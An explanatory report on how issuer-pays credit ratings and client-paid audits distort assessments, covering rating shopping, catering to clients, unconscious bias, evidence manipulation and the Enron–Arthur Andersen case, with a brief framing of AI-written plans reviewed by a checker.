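# Issuer-pays credit ratings, auditor independence and the review of AI plans: what happens when the assessed party chooses its assessor

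## Who pays the people who check bonds and accounts?

A credit rating is an outside firm's opinion, expressed as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. An audit is an outside firm's examination of a company's published accounts, and it ends with a signed opinion on whether those accounts are fair. Investors, lenders and regulators rely on both, mostly without paying for either. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and the audited company pays for the audit. Both also have a large say in which firm gets the work.

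### One bond and one set of accounts

In June 2026 Nassau County, just east of New York City, was preparing to sell $280 million of bonds backed by its power to tax property. S&P, one of the three dominant rating agencies, gave the bonds AA, its second-highest grade (S&P Global Ratings, *Nassau County, NY Series 2026A GO Improvement Bonds Assigned 'AA' Rating*, 2026). The manager of a small bond fund, who has no time to go through a county's finances for one purchase, might look at the grade instead. In this report, the preparer is the party whose product or statement is assessed (here the county), the checker is the party that assesses it (S&P), and the user is the party that relies on the assessment to make a decision (the fund manager).

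Company accounts involve the same roles as bond ratings. Moody's, S&P's main rival, is itself a listed company. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) gives its reported 2012 sales as $2.8 billion and its operating profit as $1.1 billion. Moody's managers prepared those accounts, an accounting firm paid by Moody's audited them, and investors relied on them when buying its shares. So Moody's, the checker when it grades a county's bonds, is the preparer when it publishes its own profits.

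Rating agencies and auditors claim different things. S&P Global Ratings (2025) uses AA to mean that a borrower's capacity to meet its commitments is "very strong". This is a forecast, which the agency calls an opinion rather than a statement of fact. The ratings have had some predictive value. By the agency's own count, 0.91% of companies rated BBB defaulted over three years, compared with 4.17% at BB and 12.41% at B. The agency also states that it performs no audit and accepts no duty to verify the information it receives.

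An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its past finances fairly, under the accounting rules, in every respect large enough to matter to a reader. The auditor checks the accounts against evidence, for example by writing to banks to confirm balances, watching a stock count and tracing a sample of invoices. The auditor does not promise that the company will survive, or that nobody inside it has stolen anything. Rating analysts usually start from audited accounts, so a bad audit can lead to a bad rating.

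An AI system that writes a plan is also a preparer. It may state the plan's assumptions, expected effects and risks, and a second AI model or a person then checks the plan before somebody approves it. The preparer does not pay the checker, but it is not obvious how many of the problems with ratings and audits remain when there is no fee.

### Ratings for sale to investors

John Moody published the first bond ratings in April 1909, in a book on railroads, then the largest corporate borrowers in the United States. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) studies how the book affected the market. Moody graded nearly 1,300 bonds on an eleven-step scale from Aaa to E. He based the grades mainly on the share of a railroad's earnings left after it had paid the interest on the bond and on all debt ranking ahead of it. He sold the book to investors and, unlike the publishers of ordinary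 investor manuals, took no advertising.

Almost everything Moody used to grade bonds was already public. A simple formula applied to published figures reproduces more than 80% of the variation in his grades. Yet when he graded a bond lower than its price had implied, its yield (the return that buyers demanded) rose by 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for the bonds he graded. No rule in 1909 required anyone to use his grades, so the effect must have come from the grades themselves, or from how easy they were to read.

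Poor's followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924, all selling to investors. (Poor's and Standard merged in 1941 to form S&P.) Borrowers still tried to influence their ratings. Drawing on a 1938 study, Partnoy (1999) recounts the story in *Two Thumbs Down for the Credit Rating Agencies* that one bank offered Moody's stock options in return for a better grade, and that some companies let an agency know they "could do something" for it if a rating went up. But an agency that accepted risked losing its subscriptions, which were its only source of income.

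### When regulators began to use the grades

In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises national banks, ruled that banks could keep bonds graded BBB or better on their books at the purchase price, but had to write down anything lower. In February 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. Partnoy reports that more than 1,000 of about 2,000 listed bonds failed this test. The agencies had previously graded bonds only after their sale, but the 1936 ruling gave borrowers good reason to get a grade before selling.

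State insurance regulators began using ratings over the following decades, and pension regulators did so in the 1970s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, tied the capital that securities firms must hold to the grades of the bonds they owned. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) describes a risk this created, that a bogus agency might give AAA to anyone who paid and DDD to anyone who did not. The SEC therefore counted only the grades of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", and it immediately put Moody's, S&P and Fitch on the list. It admitted four more firms over the next 25 years, but mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

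Rules like these make a favourable rating valuable whether or not anyone believes it. Suppose a bank's bond manager is sure that a BBB bond deserves BB. The grade is useless to her as information, but under the 1936 rule it determines whether she may buy the bond and whether other banks may later buy it from her. The BBB grade gives the bond more potential buyers and makes it easier to sell, so the bond can be worth more to her with the wrong grade than with the right one. Other investors also have to watch the grade, whatever their own analysts think, because a bond that banks must refuse is harder to sell. By White's figures, banks held more than a third of all outstanding bonds in 1945.

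Partnoy calls this a "regulatory license". Along with information, the agency sells a bond's eligibility to be bought by regulated buyers. He illustrates it with a private company that grades meat. While shoppers are free to ignore its grades, the company has to grade accurately or lose business. Then the government rules that people may buy only meat stamped Grade A by an approved grader. The company can now pass meat padded with fat and filler, as long as it keeps the government's approval, because even shoppers who distrust the stamp can't buy meat without it.

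Partnoy argues that modern ratings are valuable because of the license, not because of the information they provide. The 1909 evidence counts against this as a general claim, since Moody's ratings moved prices when there was no license to sell. The two sources of value have been hard to separate since the 1930s, which is why Bernstein and colleagues studied 1909. Even if the license accounts for only part of a rating's value, it creates a problem. When a rule requires a rating, users can no longer punish a bad rating agency simply by ignoring it.

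### Why the agencies began to charge borrowers

In the late 1960s, rating agencies began to switch to the issuer-pays model, in which the issuer of a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. S&P started charging cities and towns in 1968. When a reporter asked one of its vice presidents whether this might create a conflict of interest, he said it would not. For company bonds, Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*).

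Nobody has firmly established why rating agencies began charging borrowers instead of investors. One possible reason is that photocopiers were spreading through offices at the time, so an investor could copy the pages he needed from a friend's manual. Another is the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970, which frightened lenders and may have made sound borrowers willing to pay for someone to vouch for them. White points out that frightened lenders should also have been willing to pay more. A third is regulation. Borrowers needed a rating to sell their bonds to banks and insurance companies, and the agencies eventually noticed that they could charge for it. White also allows that the change may have been an accident. Newspapers, for comparison, get their money from readers, advertisers or both, and there is not always a deep reason for the mix.

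The photocopier fits the dates best. Regulation fits poorly as the trigger, because the bank rule was more than thirty years old when the agencies switched, and the SEC's list came only after both had done so. But copying explains only why money from investors was drying up. The obvious reason borrowers agreed to replace it is that they needed a grade. Both factors probably contributed, and White thinks they are the two most likely explanations. By the late 1990s, according to Partnoy, issuers supplied 95% of the agencies' revenue, typically paying two or three basis points of the amount borrowed, or $20,000 to $30,000 on a $100 million bond.

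Photocopying ratings is an example of an older problem, free-riding, in which people who can use something without paying for it tend not to pay. Suppose a rating costs $20,000 to produce and is worth $100 to each of 500 funds, or $50,000 in total. The rating is worth producing, but each fund does best if the others pay and the rating leaks out. If enough funds wait for that, no rating is produced. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) reaches the same result in a formal model: charging investors is efficient if something stops the free-riding, and otherwise the market produces too little information. In 2013, Egan-Jones was the only one of the ten agencies on the SEC's list still funded entirely by subscribers.

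S&P defends the issuer-pays model on the grounds that the public gets the ratings free and can scrutinize them. It adds that borrowers give the agency information it might not otherwise see. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because companies unhappy with a rating in the 1920s and 1930s were already inviting the agencies to examine private figures without paying them.

Companies pay their own auditors for much the same reasons, and the case for it is stronger. A large listed company may have hundreds of thousands of shareholders, who change every day, and its lenders and suppliers read the accounts too. None of them would commission an audit alone. The company has the ledgers and can sign one contract on behalf of them all, and the cost comes out of profits that belong to the shareholders anyway. American law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the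 1930s, so somebody has to hire an auditor every year. The weakness of this arrangement is that a company acts through its managers, and the auditor is examining the managers' own statements. Enron is the usual example. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001.

### Four powers that "who pays" runs together

The phrase "who pays" usually covers four separate powers, which different people can hold: choosing the checker, paying it, dismissing it and supplying its evidence. The railroads of 1909 did not choose or pay John Moody and could not dismiss him, but he worked almost entirely from figures they had published.

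Payment, taken alone, may matter least of the four. Partnoy notes that a borrower recovers the agency's fee by paying investors slightly less on the bond, so investors bear the cost under either model. Under issuer-pays, however, they lose the ability to withhold the money. White locates the conflict of interest mainly in choice, since the issuer selects the rater. An agency can also rate a bond without being asked, which takes choice away from the borrower, but unsolicited ratings can be abused too. A Colorado school district sued Moody's in 1995, claiming that the agency had marked its bonds down to punish it for hiring someone else. The courts dismissed the case.

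The threat of dismissal matters less when the checker has many clients. Thousands of companies and governments issued ordinary bonds, so Moody's had little to fear from losing any one of them. White thinks this helped keep the agencies fairly honest for three decades after issuers began paying them. The mortgage security ratings that failed before the 2008 crisis came from a different market. Managers can also have influence over a checker they have no formal power to dismiss. Since 2002, a committee of the board has had the legal job of hiring and firing the auditor of a listed American company, but the managers still deal with that auditor all year.

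Control over evidence is the power that reformers find hardest to take from the assessed party. Bankers told Partnoy privately that issuers "cleanse" their balance sheets before showing them to the agencies, and an agency that does not verify what it receives will rate the cleansed version. Changing who pays would not prevent this. Auditors are better placed because they can write to the company's bank themselves, but the company still decides which records exist and how quickly the auditor sees them.

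### Leniency and accuracy

Leniency is how favourable a checker's assessments are on average, and accuracy is how well they predict or match what is true. People who suspect a checker of bias tend to look for leniency, because it is easy to measure, and then call it inaccuracy. Three imaginary agencies grading the same 300 bonds illustrate the difference.

| Bonds | Chance of default within three years | Strict agency | Agency that lifts everyone | Agency that favours 20 clients |
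|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | BBB | A | BBB |
| 100 | 4% | BB | BBB | BB |
| 100 | 12% | B | BB | B for 80, BBB for 20 |

The agency that raises every rating is a full grade more lenient than the strict one, but it predicts defaults exactly as well because it ranks the bonds in the same order. A user who knows this can read every grade one step lower and lose no information. The agency with favourites is only about an eighth of a grade more lenient on average, but it has done real damage because users can't tell which 20 of its 120 BBB bonds are twelve times as likely to default as the rest.

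Otherwise harmless leniency matters when a rule depends on the letter grade. If banks may hold anything graded BBB or better, they can buy 100 of these bonds under the strict agency's grades and 200 under those of the agency that raises every grade. Real agencies have shown some of this drift. Cantor and Packer (1994) found in *The credit rating industry* that ratings ranked default risk accurately, but the meaning of a given letter varied over time and between agencies. Regulators still mostly treated the letters as interchangeable. *Multiple ratings and credit standards* (Cantor and Packer, 1996) found that smaller agencies gave higher grades on average than Moody's and S&P, and that issuers' choice of which agencies to ask explained at most half of the difference.

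Grades can also rise because the checker has learned something. After S&P began charging companies in 1974, its grades rose by about a fifth of a category. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the conflict of interest, while *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) presents evidence that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default. Both sets of measurements can be correct. The measures for audits are cruder. The share of companies that get a clean opinion shows leniency, and the share of those companies that later have to correct their accounts is a rough sign of inaccuracy. The second measure is not enough by itself, because an auditor who approved nothing would be useless but have no corrections counted against it.

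## How does being hired by the assessed party bend a judgement?

An assessment can mislead its users even when the checker is honest. The preparer may ask several honest checkers for a view and publish only the most favourable. An honest checker may also rely on evidence that the preparer has arranged, or come to favour the preparer without noticing. Some checkers knowingly soften a judgement to keep the work. All four problems make assessments too favourable, so we cannot tell them apart by counting high grades, but they need different remedies.

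### Three honest agencies and one published grade

Rating shopping means asking several agencies for ratings and publishing only the most favourable. Suppose an issuer asks three unbiased agencies to rate a bond that deserves BBB. Each agency's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the rating scale), so about two-thirds of its ratings land within a notch of the truth. On this bond, the three errors are +0.9, −0.1 and −0.8. They cancel out, but the issuer publishes only the first rating, so the bond looks almost a notch better to investors than it is.

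Publishing the better of two honest ratings inflates the grade by about 0.56 notches on average, if the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one notch. The better rating is above the average of the two by half the gap between them. The gap has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 notches, and its average size is 0.80 times that, or 1.13 notches. The average inflation is 0.85 notches for the best of three ratings and 1.03 for the best of four.

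These figures apply when the agencies' errors are independent. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, such as the same flawed accounts, the best of three ratings is only 0.60 notches too high. Inflation is also proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so if that doubles, the best of three independent ratings is 1.69 notches too high.

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the 2008 crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argue that the arrangement went wrong after more than thirty years because the securities had become more complex. Agencies make small errors when they rate a simple bond, so they mostly agree and an issuer gains little by asking several of them. Their errors are larger with a complicated security, so they disagree, and a second or third opinion can be worth a lot of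 money to the issuer.

Ratings shopping matters most near a regulatory cutoff. If a bond falls half a notch short of the grade that banks need, one honest agency has a 31% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that at least one agency passes it rises to 52% with two honest agencies and 67% with three.

Investors don't know how many agencies an issuer consulted, which makes it hard to correct for rating shopping. If every issuer consulted exactly three and everybody knew this, investors could subtract 0.85 notches from each published grade. The remaining errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 notches, smaller than that of a single agency's errors. Brian Clarkson, a former president of Moody's, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on", and that the market could not see which agencies had looked at a deal without getting the job.

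*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models a market in which issuers never pay to publish a bad report, so bad ratings stay hidden. Suppose each agency is honest and reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. With one agency, 20% of bad investments reach the market with a good rating. With two agencies, 36% do, because the issuer needs only one of them to be wrong.

In the market with two agencies, an investor may see only a single "good". If the issuer asked both agencies, the other must have answered "bad", because the issuer would have published a second "good". The two ratings cancel out, and the chance that the investment is good is back to 50%. An investor who doesn't account for the unpublished rating puts it at 80%. This is why Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies can serve a market worse than one, even though two opinions contain more information.

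### When a reputation is worth less than a fee

A rating agency caters when it loosens its own standard to match a rival or win a client. Agencies usually reply that no fee is worth their reputation. S&P told the SEC in 2002 that the value of its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence".

Bolton and colleagues turn this reply into arithmetic. An agency has privately concluded that an investment is bad. If it reports this, the issuer declines to buy the report, and the agency earns nothing today but keeps its future business. If it reports "good", it collects the fee and also keeps its future business, unless the investment defaults and investors realize what happened. So the agency inflates when:

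fee > chance of detection × value of future business

Suppose a rating agency earns a fee of 1 only if it inflates the rating, and loses future business worth 15 if it is caught. With a 5% chance of detection, it expects 15.25 from inflating and 15 from honesty, so it inflates. With a 20% chance, it expects 13 from inflating, so honesty pays better. The two choices pay the same when the chance of detection is one in fifteen, or about 6.7%.

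The chance of detection depends on the economy as well as on the agency. In the model, it equals the chance that the agency's bad verdict was right multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If the agency is right 80% of the time and a quarter of bad investments default, the chance of detection is 20%. In a boom, a struggling borrower can often refinance or sell, so perhaps only one bad investment in sixteen defaults. The chance of detection then falls to 5%, and the same agency does better by inflating its ratings.

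Even these figures overstate how much concern for reputation deters a rating agency from lying. The model assumes that after a default investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake, which Bolton and colleagues call a "somewhat extreme assumption". Borrowers that looked sound do sometimes fail, so a default doesn't prove that the agency lied. If investors recognized only one lie in four, a 20% chance of default would again mean a 5% chance of detection.

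The agency can charge more for an inflated rating when more investors trust ratings. Suppose an issuer without a rating can sell one unit to every investor and make a total profit of 0.8. With a top rating, trusting investors buy two units each at a higher price, while sophisticated investors, who know that the agency inflates, buy nothing. The issuer would make 2 if everyone were trusting. If 90% are trusting, it makes 1.8, so the rating is worth 1.0 to it and the agency can charge up to that much. If only half are trusting, the issuer makes 1.0 and the rating is worth just 0.2. If inflating puts future business worth 0.75 at risk, the agency inflates when 90% of investors are trusting, because the fee can exceed the possible loss, and stays honest when only half are.

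Booms can therefore weaken reputation as a check on rating agencies, since fewer bad investments fail and, as Bolton and colleagues argue in their 2010 revision, investors have less reason to do their own research. Even a capable pension fund manager has little reason to question a grade if their pay barely depends on how the bonds perform. Investors can even buy bonds whose grades they know are inflated, because a rule requires the grade or because, as Pagano and Volpin note in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options* (2010), their bonuses reward taking risks.

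*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models an agency that builds its reputation over time, and finds that fear of losing that reputation is often not enough to keep its ratings accurate. The agency may rate accurately for years, until investors trust it, and then exploit that trust by selling inflated ratings. The temptation is greater when more of its income comes from rating complex products. An inflated rating is worth buying only if investors trust the agency, so a long record of accuracy is weaker evidence that its next rating is accurate than it seems.

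By contrast, Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, build a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay. Their result does not contradict the earlier ones, because whether reputation works depends on how often false ratings come to light, how many users take ratings at face value and how large current fees are compared with future ones. A model cannot supply these numbers, which differ from one market to another.

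This also leaves out how the client responds to an honest answer. An agency has a reputation with investors for being strict and one with issuers for being easy, and it can lose business by damaging either. Suppose an honest "bad" loses the agency today's fee and all the client's future business. If that future business is worth more than 2 of the 15, inflating the rating pays even at a 20% chance of detection. An audit office that depends on one large company can easily be in this position.

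### Bias that the checker does not notice

The inequality describes someone who knows the right answer and decides whether to report it. Most auditors would say this doesn't describe them, and a group of psychologists and economists agrees, arguing that the client's interest affects the judgement itself while the auditor is still reading the file.

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described one test of whether auditors favour the side that hires them in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). All the participants read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor for one side. The auditors first gave a valuation for their client, and the sellers' auditors gave higher valuations than the buyers' auditors. The experimenters then asked the auditors to estimate privately what impartial experts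 would say the company was worth, and rewarded them financially for accuracy. Estimates from the sellers' auditors still averaged 30% higher than those from the buyers' auditors.

The same article reports a test in which 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm read five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were judging, and half by a company doing business with it. Although no money changed hands and there was no client to lose, those who imagined working for the company itself were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

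An older experiment helps to show when the bias sets in. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student in each pair represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming close, and then tried to settle. When the students knew their sides before reading, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their sides only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. The papers and the incentives were the same, so most of the bias must have arisen while the students were reading.

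Forensic psychology offers better evidence than the students' motorcycle dispute that the effect persists in paid professional work. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The differences reached about 0.85 standard deviations and were larger on the scale that required more personal judgement.

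The evidence on auditing itself is less one-sided. Ronald King (2002) ran a laboratory game in which students played auditors deciding whether to trust a manager. Friendly but meaningless messages from the manager made them too trusting, but the effect disappeared when the auditors belonged to a close group with its own norms. Real auditors work in teams and a partner reviews their files, so an experiment on isolated individuals may overstate the bias in a firm. It may also understate the bias, because participants pretend to have a client for a few minutes, while a real auditor may work with the same client for ten years.

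Telling users about the conflict may not be enough to protect them. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, notes that the disclosure rules in America's 2006 law on rating agencies would be enough if investors could fully adjust for the bias, but argues that many cannot. An experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), shows one way this adjustment fails. Participants briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance and guessed its value. Advisers could study the jar closely before suggesting a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

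| Adviser earns more when the guess is | User knows this | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| High | No | about $20 | about $17 |
| High | Yes | about $24 | about $18 |

Users who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by nearly $3 more than users who did not know, but the advisers had inflated it by $4. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the discount, or because the warning made them feel entitled to. The users ended up with worse guesses and less money than if nobody had told them about the conflict.

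This result has not held everywhere. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) ran a later experiment and stated their finding in the title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, and they then gave better advice. Disclosure seems to help when it discourages people from taking on a conflict. Rating agencies and auditors whose clients pay them cannot turn the conflict down without changing their business, so the coin experiment is the closer comparison for them.

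### Working from the client's evidence

An honest assessor can still reach the wrong answer if the assessed party controls what it sees. Moody's told the SEC in 2002 that "most issuers operate in good faith", but that it sometimes doubted whether their numbers gave the full story. Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2013), in *Credit Ratings*, explain why closer scrutiny may not solve this problem.

In their model, an issuer sells an asset in each of two periods. Honest issuers never manipulate evidence, but opportunistic ones may do so when the asset is bad. The agency always reports what it finds, and everyone knows how closely it examines the evidence. If it catches 20% of attempts at manipulation and opportunists with a bad asset try half the time, 40% of their bad assets get a high rating. If the agency then improves and catches 50% of attempts, the opportunists respond by trying 80% of the time,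 and 40% of their bad assets still get a high rating.

Closer scrutiny encourages manipulation because it makes a high rating more believable, so buyers pay more for a highly rated asset. It also fails to deter, because in this model an issuer whose attempt fails just gets the low rating it would have got anyway. The issuer suffers only if the manipulation succeeds and the asset then fails, because buyers in the second period then know what kind of issuer it is. Closer scrutiny starts to help once opportunists are manipulating every time and cannot do more of it. In this example, that happens when the agency catches 60% of attempts. At 70%, only 30% of their bad assets get a high rating.

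So an agency that cares about accuracy may decide not to look closely at all, even if looking costs almost nothing. This also means an outsider cannot judge an agency's effort from its error rate. The result has limits. In a 2016 revision, Cohn and colleagues find that better screening can increase manipulation when the cost of manipulating is moderate, so a large enough penalty could change the outcome.

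A preparer can also get a flattering grade without falsifying anything, if it knows how the checker decides. Agencies sold advice on what rating a planned deal would get, which Bolton and colleagues compare to a teacher who hands out the exam questions and explains the answers. Pagano and Volpin point out that letter grades make this easier. An issuer that knows the cutoff for a grade can build a security that only just clears it, so bonds cluster at the bottom of each grade. Each grade may be correct, but an investor who expects a typical AA bond gets one that is almost an A.

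### Which remedies should work

If the problem is that issuers shop for ratings, it should help to publish every rating an issuer requests or to have someone else choose the agency. Cole and Cooley find that the issuer-pays market is efficient if issuers are forced to disclose their ratings, and that ratings are less informative otherwise. Changing the fee should help much less. In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three big agencies that issuers would pay them up front, whatever the rating. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still withhold ratings it dislikes.

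Catering should respond to anything that changes the inequality. Inspections, or independent repeats of a sample of the checker's work, raise the chance of detection, and fines raise the penalty for being caught. An up-front fee that does not depend on the grade removes the immediate temptation to cater, but the checker can still hope for future work. Pagano and Volpin expect issuers to compare the agencies' rating models and keep returning to the most generous one. To stop that, somebody other than the preparer has to choose the checker. Coffee (2010), in *Ratings Reform*, would let investors choose the agency while the issuer keeps paying, at least for complex securities. If catering works as the models describe, that should make ratings more accurate even with the issuer paying.

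Fines will probably do less against unconscious bias, because people cannot easily correct a bias they don't know they have, and paying participants to be accurate did not remove it in the experiments. Disclosure will probably do little or make things worse. Cutting the tie to the client should help, as should having the checker study the evidence before learning which answer the client wants. Team review may also help if the reviewers don't work for the same client.

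None of this gives the checker better evidence, nor does changing who pays. If the preparer's control of the file is the main problem, accuracy should improve when the checker can get facts from someone other than the preparer, when outsiders can examine the underlying data, or when a preparer is penalized for a doctored file even if the checker catches it in time.

Reforms rarely isolate one of these explanations. If a regulator assigns checkers at random, the preparer can no longer shop for a favourable one, the checker has no client to please, and the loyalty that comes from being hired weakens. An improvement would show that choice mattered without showing why. Reforms that leave the client relationship alone are more informative. If inspections and fines make audits more accurate while companies still choose and pay their auditors, then auditors could have avoided at least some of their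 earlier errors by trying harder.

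## What went wrong at Enron and Arthur Andersen?

Enron, a Houston company that owned pipelines and traded gas and electricity, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Arthur Andersen had audited it for sixteen years and given its accounts a clean opinion every year. A few weeks before the filing, Enron admitted that its accounts had been wrong since 1997.

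Two inquiries established most of the facts. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) traced the deals for Enron's own board in *Report of Investigation*. They could not compel anyone to talk, and Winokur took no part in judging the directors because he had chaired the board's finance committee when it approved some of the deals. Andersen's managing partner, Andrews (2002), dismissed the result as "nothing more than a self-review" in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2002) could issue subpoenas, and it criticized the board more harshly in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*.

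### A hedge that Enron paid for itself

By early 2000 Enron's stakes in technology and energy companies had risen sharply. Enron revalued them every quarter and counted any change as profit or loss, so it wanted protection against a fall in their value. A company normally gets this from a hedge, in which an outsider agrees to cover the loss for a fee. Many of Enron's stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an ordinary hedge, so Enron helped create a company called Talon to provide one. Talon was the first of four such vehicles, known as the Raptors.

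The accounting rules let Enron treat Talon as an outsider on two conditions. An independent owner had to control it, and that owner had to supply at least 3% of its assets and keep the money at risk. The owner was LJM2, an investment partnership run by Andrew Fastow, who was also Enron's chief financial officer. The deal went like this:

1. In April 2000 LJM2 put $30 million in cash into Talon. Enron put in its own shares, and rights to more shares, with a market value of about $537 million. Talon could not sell them for three years, so Enron priced them about 35% lower and took back an IOU for $400 million.
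2. Enron paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50 each, when they were trading at $68. Enron was betting against its own share price. Powers and colleagues could see little commercial sense in this except as a way to get money to LJM2.
3. Talon paid LJM2 $41 million. Fastow's partnership now had its $30 million back with $11 million on top, but on paper the original $30 million was still at risk.
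4. Only then did Talon agree to cover any losses on a list of Enron's investments, in return for any gains.

One of those investments was a large stake in Avici Systems, whose shares peaked at $162.50 on August 3, 2000. Enron and Talon agreed on their contract around mid-September, when the shares stood at about $95, but dated it August 3. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why the two sides chose that date. The earlier date allowed Enron to offset a loss of nearly $75 million that quarter, because Talon now owed it that amount. Fastow signed for Talon, and LJM2, which already had its money, had little reason to object.

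Enron still bore the loss. Enron calculated that Talon could absorb about $217 million of losses, but $187 million of that was the discount on Enron's shares. Talon could pay Enron only with shares that Enron had given it, so the arrangement worked only while Enron's share price held up. In early 2001, both the investments and the share price fell. Enron put more of its own stock into the Raptors and reported a loss of $36.6 million on them instead of $504 million. It closed them in September.

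Powers and colleagues worked out what Enron would have reported without the four Raptor vehicles. The figures are pre-tax profits in millions of dollars and exclude a $710 million charge for closing the vehicles.

| Quarter | Reported | Without the Raptors |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| October–December 2000 | 286 | −176 |
| January–March 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| April–June 2001 | 530 | 490 |
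| July–September 2001 | −210 | −461 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

Honest accounts would have shown a loss at the end of 2000, although Enron might have sold some of its investments earlier if it had been unable to hide their decline. The rating agencies did not cut Enron below investment grade until November 2001, after newspapers exposed its partnerships and a rescue merger failed.

### What the account was worth, and to whom

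Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000. The Senate subcommittee attributed about $25 million of this to the audit and $27 million to consulting. Fox News reported, based on documents that congressional investigators had obtained, that Andersen's partners thought the total could reach $100 million a year.

Andersen had about 2,300 audit clients in early 2002, so the firm could have survived losing Enron as a client. The Houston office had more to lose. Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules* reports that Carl Bass, a partner there, testified that Enron was the office's largest engagement. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, presumably had more to lose than anyone.

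If Duncan approved bad accounts and the truth came out, every Andersen office would suffer, but if he refused and Enron left, he and the Houston office would bear most of the loss. This weakens the argument that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any fee, because Andersen could have every reason to protect its name and still depend on a partner with strong reasons to keep the client happy.

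### What Andersen's reviewers knew

Andersen's staff had doubts long before the collapse. In February 1999 Duncan briefed the audit committee of Enron's board, and wrote in his notes that Andersen was "on board" with Enron's accounting practices but that "many push limits". In May, Benjamin Neuhausen, one of the firm's accounting specialists, learned of the plan to let Fastow run a partnership that would trade with Enron. He wrote to Duncan, "Conflicts galore," and asked why any director in their right mind would approve it. Duncan replied that he "couldn't agree more" that it was a bad idea, but he insisted only that Enron's chief executive and board approve it, which they did.

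On February 5, 2001, fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, the size of the partnership deals and Enron's dependence on what they called "intelligent gambling". They kept the client because they thought Andersen had the people and processes to manage the risk. The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago* reports that Andersen later described the meeting as a standard annual review. A good review should raise such worries, but a week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had checked the disclosures about these deals and would give the accounts a clean opinion. The directors had heard once or twice a year that Enron's accounting was high-risk, but they told the Senate subcommittee that they could not recall Andersen ever objecting to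 any of it.

Bass, a member of the Professional Standards Group, the specialists whom Andersen's audit teams consulted on difficult questions, did object. CNN/Money (2002) reported that in February 2000 he wrote that he was "still bothered" by an Enron partnership that he thought had no real substance. He also questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with Blockbuster, the video rental chain. Enron complained about him, and an Andersen executive noted, "Client sees need to replace Carl," according to Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*. Bass testified that Duncan had appealed to Enron on his behalf, but that Enron's chief accounting officer would not give way. Andersen then took Bass off Enron matters, in March 2001 according to the Senate subcommittee or in 2000 according to CNN/Money.

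The specialists were a sensible safeguard because they were not part of the team that depended on Enron. But the audit team could overrule them, and the client could get one of them removed. Federal prosecutors later alleged that Duncan's team had "directly contravened" the specialists' approved method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. This resembles rating shopping inside a single firm, since Enron could get a more favourable answer without changing auditors, by influencing which Andersen accountants had a say. Investors saw one signed opinion a year and could not tell whether the specialists had been overruled.

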